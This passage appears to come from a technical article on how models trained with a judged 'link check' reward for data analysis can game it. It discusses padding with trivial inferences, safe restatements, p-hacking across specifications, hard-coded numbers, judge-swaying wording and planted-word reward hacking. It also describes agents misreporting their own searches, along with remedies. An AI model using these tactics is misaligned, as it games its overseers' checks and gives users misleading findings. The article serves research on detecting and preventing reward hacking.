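Padding and guessing are predictions from the formulas. Jin and colleagues describe redundant derivations among the training failures, but those appeared when they rewarded only the final answer.

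### Conclusions that are too safe

A conclusion that only restates a table always follows from it. If the reward depended only on whether the conclusion follows from the computation, "55% of frequent callers left" would earn full reward as an answer to "What matters most for churn?", even though it doesn't answer the question.

VeriGraph's final mark only mildly discourages safe answers, because relevant claims that state the obvious still score 2 out of 3. With the plain sum, a safe answer containing one trivial inference scores 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 2.67. Answer A, which ranks the two factors, scores 3.00 if the judge accepts its inference and 1.50 if the judge rejects it. If the judge wrongly rejects rankings like A's more than about 22% of the time, the safe answer scores higher on average. A stricter judge can therefore lead a model to give safer answers.

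The payments report contains many safe claims, such as that the data cover five merchants and 49 merchant categories. It also states that, between 8 and 10 in the morning, the dispute rate is highest at 8 o'clock, at 6.43%. This is accurate but could mislead a reader, because it draws attention to a period when the dispute rate is below the overall rate of 7.79%.

The remedy is a separate term for answering the question. For the churn question, an answer could earn credit for its links only if it compares at least two factors, names one and states the measure. A and B both meet this requirement because it does not favour either factor, and a program can check most of it.

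### Searching for a clean result

A more serious problem is that a model can run many analyses and choose which one to report. In the churn table, the top factor depends on the measure, so a model could compute several rankings and report whichever gives the neatest story, using only real numbers and sound inferences.

By running more analyses, a model can find apparent effects in pure noise. When no effect exists, twenty independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one significant result about 64% of the time.

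Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether agents do this. They simulated trials of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants, half randomly assigned to the programme. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose which participants to include, how to specify the regression, and which of nine outcomes to analyse, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The agents had instructions to provide a "compelling, defensible finding" and to discuss its exploratory nature.

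An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 data sets (98%), compared with 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. Testing each of the 18 outcomes once would give at least one significant result in about 60% of data sets if the outcomes were independent, so the GPT-6-Luna agent probably searched through subgroups or specifications as well.

Individually, the analyses were sound. When the researchers ran the agents' saved code on new data with no effect, it gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about the rate expected from a correct 5% test. A link check would have passed a claim that accurately described one of these results.

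The researchers repeated the test with data from three published studies, after shuffling the treatment or inventing one so that no effect could exist. The agent reported significant results in 97.1% of these data sets, so the pattern isn't limited to simulated data.

Agents can also overstate the conclusion instead of searching for a more favorable result. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code and Codex the immigration data from the study by Breznau and colleagues, with 20 runs per condition. One prompt asked the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The number of runs that declared support for the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 with Claude Code, but only from 3 to 5 with Codex. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and significant rose only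 from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

A link check could catch much of this second behaviour, provided the judge receives all the estimates, because a verdict of "supported" doesn't follow when most of them are compatible with zero. If the judge receives only the estimates the agent selected, the verdict may look justified.

Reviewing the finished report is not enough either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as each agent decided what to try next. Choosing which model to report widened the gap. An AI reviewer given a summary of each reported analysis found no major error in 86% of them. For a sample of 40, most of the human reviewers agreed in 78% of cases.

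The influence of assigned beliefs may already be fading. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the immigration result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Yet GPT-6-Luna found significant results in nearly all the data sets without effects when asked for something compelling, so that request evidently influenced it more than an assigned opinion did.

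These agents were responding to prompts, so the experiments don't show what training on a link reward would do. But a reward for insight sets much the same goal as that prompt. VeriGraph's judge gives its top mark only to claims that go beyond the obvious, and a clear difference between groups probably looks more insightful than a finding of no difference.

### Logging and planning the analysis

One remedy is to log every analysis and show the log to the judge. The program that runs the model should keep the log, because the model's own account of its search may be unreliable. In another test by Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent ran the same regression on six welfare questions and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". In its notes, the agent described the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

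A judge with the log would expect a model that computed several rankings for the churn question to report that they differ. But the reward must count the discarded analyses. VeriGraph keeps the code in order, but the inference term in its appendix excludes any analysis that didn't lead to the submitted answer, so a model can discard an unwanted result without being penalized.

A developer can also use the log to measure how unusual the reported result is. The *m-value* from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* compares a result with those from many other plausible analyses of the same data. It is twice the share of results at least as extreme in the same direction. In the welfare example, about 12% of 811 logged analyses had a test statistic at least as negative as the reported one, so the m-value was 0.23, which is unremarkable. Because the m-value depends on which analyses are included,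 a model could learn to fill the log with variants that agree with the result it reports.

Gunsilius and colleagues instead estimate how strongly the agent's choice depended on the result:

1. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's saved code on each.
2. They sort the samples into those where the p-value is at least as small as the original one, and the rest.
3. They start the agent afresh on samples of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

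If $u$ is the original p-value, $a_1$ the share of repeat choices on favourable samples and $a_0$ the share on the others, the corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

When the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, $a_1=a_0$ and the p-value stays the same. In the welfare example, the agent repeated its choice on 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others. The correction therefore raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still significant. In the simulated trials, it reduced the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

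The correction sometimes misses real effects. When the researchers gave the programme a true effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, the corrected test detected it in 49.5% of data sets, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. The correction also requires the agent to choose the same analysis again reasonably often, which is less likely with open-ended questions. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, the agent never repeated its original choice, so there was no estimate.

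Each correction took between 240 and 1,000 new runs of the agent. At 240 runs per rollout, a training group of eight would need 1,920 extra runs for a single question. The method is therefore better suited to auditing a finished model than to scoring every rollout.

Fixing the plan in advance takes fewer resources. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes preregistration as a defence against *p-hacking*, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a small p-value. During training, the model could receive the column descriptions first and commit to a measure, a population and a decision rule before the program gives it the data. The rule might be to rank factors by difference in rates and to declare no clear winner if those differences are within 10 points of each other. The differences in the churn table are 37.5 and 30 points, so A would have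 to report no clear winner.

A program or judge has to enforce the plan. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, 8 of the 20 Claude Code runs that received the biased prompt included a decision rule in their plans. Of the 20 runs, 18 declared support, including at least six of the eight with a decision rule. One run chose a looser rule over the test its own main specification required.

A plan also prevents the model from following up on something unexpected, which is a large part of exploratory analysis. One compromise lets the model explore the data from half of the customers and test its chosen finding on the other half. A pattern that arose by chance in the first half would then have only a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% significance level in the second. The estimate would be less precise, with the 95% interval for the support-call gap widening from about 30–45 points to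 about 27–48.

### Numbers typed into the code

A model can also make an invented number look like a computed result. For example, it can write `rate = 0.55` in its code and bind the sentence "55% of frequent callers left" to that variable. VeriGraph's instructions forbid typing numbers directly into claims, but the program checks only that the variable exists.

The warehouse example shows a harmless version of this. The model typed the whole stock table into its code instead of reading it from a file. The values match the source, but the program would also have run with different ones. Jin and colleagues don't report how often models invent values this way.

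Provenance tracing can catch the simplest cases. A program follows each value back through the variables that produced it and flags any chain that never reaches a data file. It shouldn't reject every number typed into the code, because analyses legitimately use thresholds, conversion factors and figures from the user's question. It can require the model to name the source of each such number.

Tracing misses values that refer to the data but don't depend on it. If the code says `rate = 0.55 + 0 * len(customers)`, the trace leads to the customer file even though the file has no effect on the result. A program can catch this by changing the data and running the code again. If it shuffles the column that records who left, a genuine rate for frequent callers should move to about 25%, the overall rate, while the invented one stays at 55%. The change has to be one that would affect a genuine value,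 and shuffling that column wouldn't affect a count of customers.

Even this test can't detect when a model adjusts a real calculation until it produces the desired figure, for example by trying different cut-offs for "frequent". That is another form of selective reporting, and detecting it requires a log.

### Wording that sways the judge

A judge model may prefer certain ways of writing, and a model trained on its grades can turn a slight preference into a habit. VeriGraph's evaluation hints at such a preference. Five models wrote research reports both with and without a code tool. Without the tool, they received at most 20,000 characters from each file, far too little to hold a dataset like the 138,236 payments. Yet the judge gave all five higher marks for content without the tool. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 4.68 out of 5 without it and 3.67 with it.

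Jin and colleagues suspect a preference for flowing prose, which could explain this gap. The comparison doesn't prove it, since the reports may have differed in other ways, but marks for content should not normally fall when a model can compute its figures. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gives more direct evidence, from a model that learned to exploit its judge during training.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows how such a habit can develop. The company, which runs a platform for training models, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write short texts under rules such as "do not use any commas". The *visible reward* measured how well the text followed the rules. A *hidden reward* depended only on whether it contained an unrelated word, such as "silver". The prompt never mentioned the hidden reward, and the total was

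$$R=(1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}}+w\,R_{\text{hidden}},$$

where $w$ is the weight of the hidden part.

The model learned to use the planted word, and how quickly it did so depended on the visible task.

| How the rules counted | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the texts contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| All rules had to pass | Near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
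| Any one rule had to pass | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Use of the word grew fastest when the visible task was too hard or too easy to provide useful feedback. A developer should therefore choose questions on which the model can still improve. The result is also another reason not to require every claim to pass early in training, when a phrase that sways the judge might be the easiest way to earn any reward.

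Training can also make rare habits common. In a separate test with stories about an ancient forest, "midnight" appeared in 1.56% of texts before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% in 100 steps. A stock phrase such as "robust across specifications" could spread in the same way if it slightly raised the chance of acceptance.

Telling the model not to write about metals made its use of "silver" rise sharply sooner, after 41 steps instead of 64. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the rise came after 53 steps instead of 66. Larger models may respond differently. The hidden reward was also a fixed bonus for a single word, whereas a judge's preferences are usually weaker and less consistent.

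For the link check, a developer can give the judge less persuasive text to read. VeriGraph's inference judge receives the model's own reason for each step, and the model can use that reason to persuade the judge. The developer could remove it, or have another model rewrite each claim in plain words before the judge reads it. The developer can also mix in answers known to be empty and measure how many the judge accepts. During training, the developer can track which phrases become more common and compare the reward with scores from a second judge not used in training.

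### Comparison with a lucky guess

Most of these tactics don't work against answer matching, because padding and confident wording can't make a wrong number match the stored one. Its main weakness is that a model can guess correctly. On the churn question, a model that picks one of the two factors at random matches the stored answer half the time.

The link check rejects an unsupported guess, but a model can guess first and then look for a measure that supports the guess. With the churn table, it would find one whichever factor it guessed.

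| Tactic | With the link check | With answer matching | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without analysis | Fails | Passes if the guess is right | Observed in tests without data files |
| Padding with trivial inferences | Raises an averaged score | No effect | Derived from the formula |
| Restating the table | Passes unless the reward requires an answer | Fails | Derived, with examples in one report |
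| Reporting the most striking analysis | Passes | Passes only if it gives the stored answer | Observed in agents given suggestive prompts |
| Typing in a number | Passes unless a program checks its origin | Passes only if it is the stored answer | Possible by design, frequency unknown |
| Wording that sways the judge | May pass | No effect if a program compares the answers | Observed in training on other tasks |

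When a question has a reliable reference answer, a developer can require a rollout's conclusion both to follow from its computation and to match the reference. A lucky guess then fails unless the computation supports it, and an empty restatement fails because it doesn't match the reference.

Open-ended questions don't offer that protection, and tactics that work on one may also spread more easily to others. A lucky guess about churn doesn't help a model with a question about hospital waiting times, but padding or a persuasive phrase can earn reward on both. Training would reinforce the same tactic across many questions, so a developer should test for it on questions not used in training.
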